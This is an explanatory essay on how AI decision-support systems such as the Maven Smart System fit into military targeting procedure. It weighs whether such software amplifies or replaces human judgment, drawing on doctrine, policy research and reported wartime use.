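# Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Military Targeting

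## How do armed forces choose targets, and where does AI come in?

Military targeting means deciding what to act against in a war, in what order and by what means. A target can be a building, a vehicle, a person, an organization or something without physical form. In large armed forces, a staff of specialists does most of this work and a commander approves the result. In recent years, several armed forces have given these staffs AI decision support systems, which gather, sort and interpret data and offer people options, but do not fire weapons themselves. The United States uses the Maven Smart System, Israel has used Gospel and Lavender, and Ukraine uses Delta. Formally, a person still approves each strike. The dispute is over whether the software helps that person judge a proposed strike or leaves them little to judge.

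The targeting procedure is older than the AI software now used in it, and the United States has made much of its own version public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who issue doctrine for all the American services, revised their targeting manual in 2026 but have not published it. Access was already restricted in 2021, when the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* listed the joint manual as open only to holders of a military access card. Outsiders have two older editions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, from 2013 and 2018, which the Pentagon released under freedom-of-information law. The phases described here come from the 2018 edition, and details may have changed since. Individual services still publish newer manuals of their own, such as the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025).

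### The six phases

Suppose an army is preparing to cross a river, and its analysts suspect that a warehouse at the edge of a nearby town holds artillery ammunition.

The cycle begins with the commander's objectives, guidance and intent. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all services in an operation, decides that enemy guns must not be able to hit the crossing. The commander's guidance then ranks kinds of target, sets the criteria for identifying them, lists the actions that subordinates may take, and names anyone else who may validate targets or approve the target list. Staff also record the measures they will later use to judge success. Many later choices that look technical follow from these decisions.

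In phase two, target development and prioritization, the warehouse goes from a suspected depot to an entry on a draft target list. Intelligence analysts first study the system it belongs to: the factories, depots, trucks and guns that the enemy uses to shell the river. They assess how soon losing the depot would affect the guns, how fast the enemy could replace it and what reserves lie elsewhere. Their findings go into an electronic target folder, which also holds planning and legal information for other staff. Targeting officers ("targeteers" in American usage) link the warehouse to the commander's objective and move it through the lists. Nomination means proposing something as a target before anyone has approved a strike, and it happens twice. The first nomination is a request for staff to develop the warehouse as a possible target, and the second, after some checks, is a request for action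 against it in a set period.

One of those checks is vetting, in which intelligence agencies review whether the staff has correctly understood what the building is and does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise commanders to reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterization or that may have both civilian and military uses. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' conclusion. Next, in a step called validation, a board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on when and how it may use force. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies.

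A military lawyer, the judge advocate, advises throughout and reviews both the choice of target and the later assignment of forces. International humanitarian law sets three main tests for an attack:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
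- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm low, and must call off the strike if the target proves to be the wrong one.

For the warehouse, these questions are whether it holds ammunition, how many people live within range of the blast, and whether a different weapon or time of attack would avoid harming them.

A weapons planner, or "weaponeer", carries out most of the third phase, capabilities analysis. The planner uses the building's size, shape and hardness to work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the effect the commander wants. Trained and certified staff then estimate the collateral damage. If the estimate exceeds set limits, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also rule out using a numerical process alone to decide on a strike that endangers civilians.

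In phase four, the commander decides and planners assign forces. The commander usually receives a briefing on a ranked list of targets, including the warehouse, and can approve the list, reject it or approve it with changes. Commanders who sign such lists rely on other people's judgment of most entries, as they did long before AI was involved. Planners match targets with aircraft or guns, crews, munitions and refuelling, and issue the orders.

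In the fifth phase, mission planning and execution, the unit that will carry out the strike plans it in detail and checks that the warehouse still matters to the objective and that its location is accurate. The "shooter", an aircrew or a gun battery, confirms the target's identity and fires. In the sixth phase, combat assessment, staff establish what the strike hit, how well the weapon worked, what else it damaged and whether to attack again. They use these findings in the next round of targeting. The phases can overlap and run in parallel, so they do not always follow this order.

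### Planned and fleeting targets

Going through all this in advance is called deliberate targeting, and it applies when staff have time to put a target into a plan. For air strikes, the plan runs on a 72-hour schedule. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, breaks the schedule into stages. Staff spend 12 hours on objectives, about 24 on developing and nominating targets, a partly overlapping 30 on matching weapons and aircraft, and six on writing the air tasking order, the document that assigns a day's flights. Even when the system works perfectly, three or four days pass between the commander's guidance and the strike. A single cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets.

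Dynamic targeting handles whatever turns up too late for that, usually within the current 24 hours. Say a drone spots trucks leaving the warehouse with shells on the morning of the crossing. The staff then works through a shorter sequence:

1. Find: a sensor detects something that may be a target.
2. Fix: analysts establish its position and identity.
3. Track: sensors keep it in view.
4. Target: staff validate it, check the law and any restrictions, estimate collateral damage and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves the strike.
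5. Engage: the order goes to the shooter, who carries it out.
6. Assess: staff take a first look at the result.

Most of the judgment happens in the fourth step, which can be slow because so many requirements must be met. It can be shorter when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, because its crew may carry out every step from find to engage with much less coordination and approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in dynamic as in deliberate targeting, but accept that staff may know a target in less detail before a strike.

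Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in timing. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones. The warehouse is fixed, but it would become a dynamic target if analysts discovered it an hour before the crossing.

### Software that advises, weapons that act

Computers have helped with targeting for decades, and both the joint and the Air Force manuals have an appendix on automation. The newer systems bring many more kinds of data together and apply recent AI methods to them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find no single clean definition in the literature and offer one of their own, by which an AI decision support system performs all of six functions:

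- Ingest: it takes in and links data of many kinds in near real time, such as satellite images, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units and social media posts.
- Generate: it turns that data into information for a particular user. An officer who directs artillery might get a list of likely threats, their priority and the units best able to strike them.
- Enable: it lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
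- Automate: it carries out steps that follow a decision, such as formatting an order and sending it.
- Share: it passes all or part of its data to other authorized users, and can remove what they may not see.
- Interface: it exchanges data directly with other military systems, so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

Only the second of these is advice in the ordinary sense. Much of the rest is clerical, and "automate" comes after the decision. Once a person approves, Maven sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit.

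Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use a broader definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A decision support system need only describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. This definition fits the debate about targeting better, because a tool that only ranks suspects can still affect who is killed.

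An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human action once someone has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun identify two differences between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, whereas decision support can be used in almost any phase. An autonomous weapon also carries out a general decision that people made beforehand, such as "engage this type of vehicle", while decision support leaves the particular decision to its user.

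An autonomous weapon that mistakes a grain truck for an ammunition truck will attack it unless something stops the weapon, but the same mistake by decision support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The user of an autonomous weapon also has to judge whether an attack will be lawful before activating the weapon, and the worry is that circumstances will then change and make that judgment wrong. A person using decision support software judges each attack as it comes up, which raises the question of how far they may rely on the software's output.

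Three common terms describe such arrangements by what a person can do at the moment of action. With a human in the loop, the action goes ahead only if a person initiates or approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene, as with a landmine after the soldiers who laid it have left.

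A single system can move between these categories. In the American Patriot air-defence system's manual mode, an operator must order each shot. In its "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the selected target by itself, and an operator who supervises it and can halt it is on the loop. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that what a system is in practice depends as much on its settings, orders and connections to weapons as on its design. They add that software effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. The loop terms do not capture that change because they describe who can start or stop an action, not how much thought that person gives it.

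### Where software can act on the warehouse

Reported uses and proposals are very unevenly spread over the six phases.

| Phase | What software could do about the warehouse | How far this has come |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Run wargames that inform the aims of the operation | Blanchard and Bruun think meaningful support is still more aspiration than fact |
| 2. Development and prioritization | Flag the building from patterns in the data; rank it against other targets | Armed forces reportedly use AI for both nomination and ranking |
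| 3. Capabilities analysis | Suggest a munition; map nearby infrastructure for the damage estimate | An American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions; some commentators suggest the mapping |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | Schedule aircraft, crews and tankers; draft the air tasking order | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose this and found no AI system that manages the whole air tasking cycle |
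| 5. Execution | Keep a fix on the trucks; send an approved fire order to the guns | Maven already sends such orders to artillery units |
| 6. Assessment | Help to judge the damage from images and mission reports | Maven and similar tools already support this work |

The second row matters most for human judgment because software that ranks targets influences which ones people look at. If the software had passed over the warehouse, perhaps nobody would have opened a folder on it. A low rank might have put it below the cut line that planners draw when a list has more targets than the force can strike.

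There is still a good case for using software at this stage, for accuracy as well as speed. American staffs have recently done most of the work on their air target lists in spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how different commands end up with mismatched versions, which can get civilians or friendly troops killed. A single shared record would remove these mismatches.

Mistakes in a shared target folder also spread, because the weapons planner, the lawyer and the commander all depend on its description of the warehouse. If the folder is wrong and the warehouse holds grain, the planner may still choose the right bomb for the building, and the lawyer may reason correctly from a false premise. Vetting by outside agencies is the check best suited to catching such errors, since it brings in people who did not build the folder. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff keep vetting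 optional because the agencies cannot vet every target, and software that produces more target nominations does not by itself give the agencies more analysts.

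## What is the difference between amplifying a person's judgment and replacing it?

The weapons planner, the lawyer and the commander can catch a mistake in the warehouse's folder only if they form their own view of the building. AI amplifies a person's judgment if it leaves them better able to understand, weigh and reject a proposed strike. It replaces that judgment if its output determines the decision, even though a person formally approves it. The same program can do both on the same day, for different users or at different hours, so the distinction depends on how people use the software.

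### Four stages of a task

Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms have long had to decide how much work to hand to a machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered them a framework for that choice. They divide a task into four stages:

1. Acquiring information: collecting and sorting raw data, such as drone video of the town.
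2. Analysing it: turning the data into an assessment, such as "this building probably holds ammunition".
3. Selecting a decision: comparing possible actions and settling on one.
4. Acting: carrying out the choice.

Designers can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all, independently of the other three. Suppose two headquarters are interested in the warehouse. In the first, a drone flies a programmed route over the town, an interpreter studies the pictures, an officer decides on a strike and a gun crew fires. In the second, software combines the pictures with intercepted phone calls, classifies the building as a depot and proposes a strike. An officer approves, and the software sends the order to the guns. Both headquarters have a human in the loop, but in the second, people contribute only the officer's approval before the order goes out.

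The label "human in the loop" is just as coarse within the stage of selecting a decision. For this stage, the 2000 paper uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed earlier with another engineer, William Verplank. At level two, the computer offers a full set of alternatives. It narrows them to a few at level three and suggests a single one at level four. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. By level ten it acts without regard to anyone. The label fits everything up to level five, so it covers both an officer who picks from twenty options and an officer who confirms the only one on the screen.

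Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation also changes the work that remains. An interpreter who used to search video for vehicles now checks whether the software has marked them correctly, which takes a different kind of attention. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025), a policy brief by a professor of international relations, adds that focusing on the person at the end of the process draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing the data. In the second headquarters, most of the possible errors about the warehouse have already been made by the time the officer looks at it.

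### Four tests of amplification

The stages show where software works in a task, but not whether anyone still judges the result. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, a 2024 essay, defines human agency in this setting. People exercise it when they can understand and reasonably foresee a system's effects in context, make a decision, and act on it in a way that keeps someone responsible. Nadibaidze adds that analysts and operators need time and space to deliberate. Those demands suggest four tests for any use of software in targeting:

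- Evidence: the person has some information about the target that does not depend on the system's conclusion.
- Reasons: the person knows why the system proposed this target, including which data counted and how much.
- Time: the person can check the proposal before the decision falls due.
- Refusal: the person can say no without a penalty, whether that is a reprimand, a missed quota or a form that only refusals require.

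These are rules of thumb with no legal force. An officer who meets all four may still bomb a grain store by mistake, because meeting them shows only that a person is judging, and people can also judge badly. But failing any one of them is serious. For example, an officer with plenty of time but no outside evidence can do little except look at the same score for longer.

Whether the user has evidence and reasons depends largely on what the software displays, but time and the freedom to refuse depend on how the headquarters is run. A manufacturer therefore cannot guarantee that its software will amplify the user's judgment, and testing the software alone cannot show that it does.

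### Four kinds of output

Suppose first that software draws a box around a truck in the drone video and labels it a military vehicle. The analyst can still see the truck, its load and the people near it, and can disagree with the label without knowing how the software chose it. This comes close to amplifying the analyst's judgment. It works less well if the analyst starts looking only at the boxes and misses a family sheltering behind the truck, or if boxes appear faster than anyone can examine them.

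Examining the evidence independently also helps less when the analyst and the software share a mistaken assumption. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), gives the example of software that identifies threats from the way people walk. The software may mark a civilian with a disability as a threat because its training data did not include the way that person moves. If the analyst looks at separate evidence and also finds the walk suspicious, the mistake is likely to go unnoticed.

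Now suppose that the software ranks forty buildings by their likely importance to the enemy's guns and puts the warehouse third. The analyst can still open every entry, but the rank compresses many judgments into one number, so the reasons behind it matter more than they did for the truck. If the display shows that night-time lorry traffic raised the warehouse's score, an analyst who knows that farmers deliver grain at night during the harvest can discount that traffic, which they couldn't do if they saw only the rank. Staff in a hurry may also never reach the lower entries.

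A confidence threshold is the score above which a system's classification counts as good enough to act on. A list that stops at the threshold hides everything that scores below it. Suppose the town has 200 buildings, of which 20 are depots. With a high threshold, the software lists 12 depots and three other buildings. With a lower one, it lists 18 depots and 30 other buildings. The lower threshold finds six more depots but also lists 27 more of the other buildings. No calculation can determine which threshold is right, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a depot and how bad it is to bomb a building that is not one.

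The officer who receives the list can still check the buildings on it against photographs, but cannot ask about the ones left out. If the list omits the scores, a building that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one that passed easily. Whoever set the threshold made part of the judgment, perhaps weeks earlier and with no particular building in mind. Blanchard and Bruun associate this sort of general advance decision with autonomous weapons, but a threshold brings some of it into decision support.

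Finally, suppose the commander receives one complete plan: the warehouse, two guided bombs, an aircraft, a time of two in the morning and an estimate of no civilian deaths. Every figure depends on the same identification of the building, so the figures agree with one another whether or not that identification is correct. To understand the proposal, the commander has to separate and examine several steps of reasoning. Refusing the plan means giving up the aircraft's slot and starting again, so refusing is harder than approving even if nobody would punish the commander for it. Of the four outputs, this one comes closest to replacing the commander's judgment. The same plan could still pass the tests if it came with alternatives, showed the source of each figure and left an hour for questions.

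### The argument for amplification

Supporters of decision support rely on four premises, and observation could confirm or refute nearly everything in them:

1. People cannot read all the data that a modern force collects, and they judge unreliably when they are tired, rushed or afraid. This is an empirical claim.
2. Software can search and collate the data faster than people can, and accurately enough to be useful. This is empirical too, and the answer will differ from system to system.
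3. Staff use the attention this frees to judge targets more carefully. This is an empirical claim about organizations.
4. A person can still refuse any proposal. Rules can grant that power, but whether people use it is an empirical matter.

If all four hold, a person with the software should judge better than the same person without it.

Few critics dispute the first premise. Bode accepts that data overload pushes armed forces towards AI, and mentions recruitment problems in Japan and the United Kingdom as another motive. A version of the premise also appears in arguments about whether to go to war, which political leaders decide on the advice of a few senior officers. Psychologists have documented more than 200 biases in human judgment, and fatigue and strong emotion can make decisions worse. Commanders still have to rely on intuition, because they seldom have time to compare every option.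 On this view, software should sharpen their intuition and leave the decision to them. It could narrow the courses of action that the staff develops, help the commander picture how each might unfold, and use a wearable sensor to warn when the commander is exhausted.

That case identifies possible benefits but leaves open whether they outweigh the risks. It also applies imperfectly to targeting, because decisions on war are rare and occupy the most senior people in a state, while a targeting staff may handle hundreds of proposals in one cycle. Narrowing the options counts as help in this argument, but critics of targeting software object to it. The warning about exhaustion is easier to accept because it gives the commander information about their own condition, not about the warehouse.

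The second premise is well supported on speed. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes software built on the most advanced general-purpose AI as faster than human analysts and able to handle more material. In their CSET study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect benefits in nearly any repeated decision process that draws on large amounts of varied data. Accuracy is harder to establish. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts the promise of fewer errors and less civilian harm with reports from Gaza suggesting that these systems can worsen unlawful harm in some circumstances.

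The third premise is the weakest. If software saves an analyst an hour, the analyst can use it to check the warehouse again or to review twenty more buildings. The software does not determine which, and a commander who wants more targets will have the analyst review more buildings. Evidence that a system saves time therefore does not show that it improves judgment, although supporters often infer one from the other.

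Nadibaidze quotes Frank Whitworth, then director of the American agency that ran Maven, calling the system a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". That description is accurate about who gives approval, but it doesn't address how often people refuse or what happens to them when they do.

The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that searching and judging are separate tasks. British military thinking divides work this way, giving people and machines the tasks each does best. According to Bode, lists of human and machine strengths have influenced engineers since at least the 1970s, and critics have long objected that they treat those strengths as fixed. Handing over a task can create new weaknesses, such as the well-documented difficulty people have staying alert while monitoring a machine. In targeting, analysts also learn about a place by searching it. An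 analyst who has watched the town for a week may know when the grain arrives, which someone given a finished entry for the warehouse may have no reason to ask about.

### The argument for replacement

Critics also start from observable facts, but their argument ends with a claim about what judgment is:

1. The software's settings and data determine which possible targets people see. This is empirical and depends on the system.
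2. Its labels, scores and categories influence how people interpret what they see. This is an empirical claim about psychology.
3. The rate at which it produces proposals limits the time people have for each one. This is an empirical claim about how a headquarters works.
4. Someone who sees only what the system has selected, in the system's terms and with no time to check, can approve a proposal but cannot judge it. No experiment could settle this one, because it concerns the meaning of the word.

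Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the belief that decision support is harmless because it merely aids people. The two legal scholars argue that such software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and so could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that carry legal weight. Their case study is Israel's reported use of systems such as Lavender since October 2023. Because their conclusion is about the software's potential effects and relies on reports from one war, it does not establish that every ranked list has this effect.

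*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains that the belief is comfortable because errors in the software seem unimportant if a person is expected to check every output and correct them. But the person will correct only the errors that the check catches. A headquarters that tolerates a higher error rate because an officer will review each target depends more on that officer having enough evidence and time, and it may have provided neither.

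Dorsey's account of numbers supports the second premise. The proportionality test has no common unit for civilian harm and military advantage. Armed forces nonetheless use casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations and preset limits on expected civilian deaths. They did so before AI, as Dorsey acknowledges, but software produces such figures faster and for far more targets. A commander who reads "expected deaths: 2, limit: 5" may feel that the strike has been shown to be proportionate, when the figures show only that expected deaths are below a limit someone chose earlier. Dorsey accepts that the tools can sometimes help to protect civilians.

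The third premise needs a correction, because software makes a faster pace possible but commanders decide whether to adopt it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot deliberately shorten the time for verifying targets and then use the shortage to excuse a failure to take precautions. It also warns that decision support can degrade the judgment needed to obey the law, and gives automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as one cause.

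How options are selected can matter even when there are plenty of them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes this point about civilian life, where AI systems rank careers or turn "merit" and "risk" into scores before anyone chooses. People may then pick from a long list without having had any say in what went on it. The point also applies to targeting, although Ji is writing about decisions that shape one's own life and an officer considering the warehouse is deciding about other people's lives. A list of forty buildings looks like a wide choice, but all forty may be there because of one assumption about lorries. Ji also complains that debates about oversight concentrate on the professional who uses the system and neglect the person whom the decision affects. The people in the warehouse cannot contest its classification before it is bombed,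 so they depend entirely on someone else's checks.

Human staffs also choose what a commander sees, describe it in their own terms and work to a deadline. If that were enough to turn approval into a formality, commanders would have stopped judging most of their targets long before AI. This objection is partly right, so the test should be whether anyone in the chain judged the target, rather than whether the commander did. Under the older procedure, the commander may have known little about the warehouse, but an analyst had studied it and could answer questions, and a colleague could disagree. The case that human judgment has been replaced is much stronger where software nominates the warehouse and each later reader assumes that somebody else has checked it, because then everyone who approved it did so without judging it.

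### Shared choices

Bode declines to choose between the two arguments. In the policy brief, Bode writes that AI "does not replace humans" but does change them. People and machines make choices jointly, in shares that vary by task and setting, which Bode calls distributed agency. The idea comes from research on technology and society that uses the term "actant" for any person or thing that takes part in a process. On this view, agency lies in the relations between the participants, not in any one of them.

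In the warehouse case, developers chose the training images and other people labelled them. An officer set the threshold, the software produced a score, an analyst accepted it and a commander approved the strike. Asking whether "the human" or "the machine" decided leaves out most of these steps. Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum, with more room for human agency at one end and more for machine agency at the other. Data overload, automation bias and lack of time all push towards the machine end. In some air-defence systems, operators have only seconds to authorize fire, too little time to deliberate.

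Bode wants armed forces to map their own practices along this spectrum and then decide which are acceptable. Giving machines a large share of the work may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. Judging each task separately is more useful than asking whether an entire system is safe, and it fits well with the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. However, the two tasks are hard to separate. A filter that hides low-scoring buildings processes data, but it also determines which buildings anyone can nominate.

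The theory has two further limits. It offers no way to measure the shares, so two observers could put the same headquarters at different points on the spectrum with no way to settle the disagreement. It also requires very little for agency, since even a spreadsheet or a telephone takes part in a process. Distributed agency describes how a decision came about, but judging whether the people involved had enough of a share still requires something like the four tests. Bode would probably not object, since the brief insists that people must remain capable of exercising their agency.

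### Centaurs and minotaurs

So far, the person has received a proposal and responded to it. Most people in an armed force carry out instructions, which software can also issue. The defence analyst Paul Scharre introduced the phrase "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines, after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. One of his examples is an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. It could do this without human supervision, but doctrine requires an operator to authorize each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

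Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the reverse arrangement to be more common, with AI directing and people carrying out the work. They call this a minotaur, after the creature with a bull's head on a human body. They argue that the person who gives directions is easier to replace than the person who follows them. Machines already do many of the mental tasks of war well, such as combining data from several sources to identify enemy vehicles, but robots still struggle with mud, stairs and loading ammunition.

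Their examples come from civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software tells workers through handheld devices what to fetch and where to find it. The software stores goods wherever retrieval will be quickest, so workers could not find them unaided. Long-haul truck drivers follow routes that software assigns, while sensors report their speed and driving, and some drivers receive automatic penalties. Such penalties can limit the freedom to refuse. An armed force could unintentionally do something similar by recording how often each analyst rejects the system's proposals and treating a high number as poor performance.

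Sparrow and Henschke see danger in putting soldiers under a machine's direction, but they think there will often be an ethical case for it, because in fast combat it could prevent friendly-fire deaths and help soldiers survive. They also doubt that choosing targets always requires subtle judgment, since in some areas every enemy tank or submarine may be a lawful target. That is plausible in the open sea but much less so in the town with the warehouse, where the difficulty is finding out what the building is.

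As a forecast, the minotaur goes beyond the evidence from warehouses and trucking. Those businesses have an agreed aim, such as delivering a parcel quickly, and data on mistakes soon reaches their software. A targeting staff may never find out what was in a building it targeted. The image is still useful, because a commander's veto can hide how the rest of a headquarters works. A headquarters can be a centaur at the top, where the commander may be free to reject any plan, and a minotaur everywhere else, where analysts confirm whatever the software sends them and gun crews fire at the coordinates it supplies.

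### Losing the skill

All four tests concern a single decision, so they cannot detect a change that builds up over years. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff School, worry about such a change in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They base their argument on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, which is the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and to choose well. It takes more than rules and technical skill, and people acquire it only by practising. An officer who repeatedly defers to a machine learns to defer rather than to judge, which Ringquist and Thompson call moral deskilling.

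The argument holds even if the software identifies depots more accurately than the analysts do and accepting its proposals would reduce the number of mistaken strikes. An analyst who accepts them for three years may still lose the ability to recognize when the software is wrong. Its greater accuracy is a reason to defer to it on any given day, but the habit of deferring makes the analyst a weaker check on it later. Most arguments about accuracy don't account for this because they rely on comparisons with people who learned the work without the software.

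The size of the effect is still an open question. Ringquist and Thompson discuss Israel's use of AI in Gaza, but they expressly decline to say whether the officers involved lost any moral skill. Their claim is a prediction based on a theory of character. Researchers could test it by having officers assess the same targets without software before and after a long period of using it.

Neither author wants armies to give up these tools. They suggest that officers who routinely ignore software that could improve their decisions may lack prudence, which is also a virtue. They recommend teaching staff procedures both with and without AI, and training people specifically to avoid overreliance. Teaching both is also practical, because a headquarters may lose access to its software in the middle of a war and will still have to make targeting decisions.

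## What does the Maven Smart System do, and what does it leave to people?

The Maven Smart System is a platform on which American military staffs gather data, look for possible targets, match them with weapons and send out orders. People still decide which detections become targets and which targets to strike. Software now does much of the searching, sorting and drafting through which staff used to get to know a target. There is reasonable evidence that Maven saves labour, but much less on whether it makes strikes more accurate or spares civilians, and most of that evidence concerns older versions of the software.

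### From drone video to every command

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. It planned to have the video searched first by computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. To train the software, people labelled objects in existing images, completing about 150,000 images by December 2017.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, had larger ambitions. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who spoke to him every week for a year while writing a book on Maven, described them in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Cukor was an intelligence officer, and he was infuriated at having to work from analog records and being unable to get regular information even on roadside bombs. He also wanted to get around the division between intelligence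 staff, who study the enemy, and operations staff, who direct the fighting. Maven sends its results straight to operations staff. This saves time but may also remove a check, because each handover between the two staffs gave someone a chance to question the finding.

American forces began using the software within months. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, follows Manson in dating its arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir took its place and supplied the Maven Smart System, which shows the incoming data and the software's detections on one screen. "Maven" therefore refers to both the computer-vision models and the platform that displays their results, and an accuracy figure for the models does not describe the whole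 platform.

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, tested Maven in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well, but that by 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine that year, the United States also used Maven to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, identifies this phrase as a euphemism for possible targets. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command had licences for it. These headquarters each run American operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or in a field, such as space.

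In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that American forces were by then using it in the war with Iran, where it supported almost all of 13,500 strikes.

### One detection, from sensor to order

Most of what outsiders know about Maven's workflow comes from demonstrations, exercises and interviews. They therefore know more about how the platform is supposed to work than about how tired staff use it at night.

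The drone's video enters the platform alongside satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted communications and the positions of friendly units. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that more than 179 data feeds now flow into Maven. The software converts them into a common format so that staff can search and combine them. By this point, people have already decided which feeds to connect and where to send the drones. Those choices are important because a truck on a road that no sensor covers will not appear in the system.

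Computer vision then searches the video and draws a box around each object that it classifies as a possible target. On Maven's display, yellow boxes mark potential targets, while blue ones mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. An analyst looks at the picture and accepts or rejects the label. The software may correctly label an object as a truck, but the analyst still has to judge whether it is carrying shells or grain, which the outside of a truck seldom shows.

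Next, the platform links the detection with other data about the same place and puts the result on a map. Manson compares the display to Google Earth in an NPR interview that the site Stealth Edit Watch archives. The entry for one truck might contain the drone picture, a radar track and a call from a phone nearby. Someone has to judge whether all three belong to that truck. A wrong link is harder to spot than a wrong box because the combined entry looks better supported than the picture alone, even if the caller was a farmer at the roadside.

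An operator uses a tool called the Target Workbench to turn the detection into a proposed target, reject it, or move it up or down a list of priorities. In a 2026 demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click." The clicks are the same whether the operator has studied the trucks for an hour or ten seconds, so someone reading a record of them cannot tell whether anyone judged the target.

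The software also proposes a weapon. It can compare which weapons are nearest, which suit the target, how soon an aircraft could arrive and what it is carrying. A newer tool recommends which bombers and munitions to assign. An officer accepts the suggestion or picks something else, and American doctrine still requires trained staff to estimate the harm to people near the road. Handing work to software seems least troubling at this step, because the right answer depends largely on distances, loads and timings that the officer can look up.

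The platform then assembles the target, location, weapon and firing unit into a draft order. The person with authority approves, changes or refuses it, and after approval Maven sends it on. In an exercise in early 2023, staff used Maven to pass a target to an air operations center, and a B-52 bomber dropped live bombs on a training range. General John Cogbill, then newly assigned to the XVIII Airborne Corps, told a conference that the exercise series had begun as a way of passing targets digitally to a shooter, "thereby shortening a kill chain", as MeriTalk (2024) reported. "Kill chain" is military slang for the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

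A person can therefore stop the process leading to a strike on the trucks when accepting the label, judging the links, nominating the target or approving it. Only the first two steps involve looking closely at what the trucks are. An officer who joins at the nomination step can check this again because the picture and other data are still on the platform, which would not be possible with a slide that shows only a grid reference.

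### What language models added

Computer vision labels objects in pictures. A large language model works with text, so it can search thousands of reports, summarize them, answer questions about them and draft new ones. Manson told Hendrix that American forces used both kinds of AI in Maven against Iran, and that the language model was Anthropic's Claude. Press reports from the war say that Maven, with Claude inside it, analysed classified intelligence to suggest, locate and prioritize targets. Language models reportedly raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

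A language model could condense a month of reports on the depot into one paragraph for the analyst watching the trucks. This could improve human judgment because the paragraph, unlike a box around a truck, can give the analyst reasons to weigh, such as that two informants mentioned shells.

But language models sometimes make statements that their sources do not support, and these read as fluently as the correct ones. The reasons a model gives for its ranking also may not be the ones that produced it. The paragraph helps the analyst understand the target if it links to the original reports and the analyst opens them. Otherwise, it is one more conclusion to accept or reject without evidence.

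The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven for several years, now uses AI so routinely that it has a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) recounts remarks in which the agency's former director, Frank Whitworth, acknowledged this. A disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful, but it would be more useful if it also marked which statements a person had checked.

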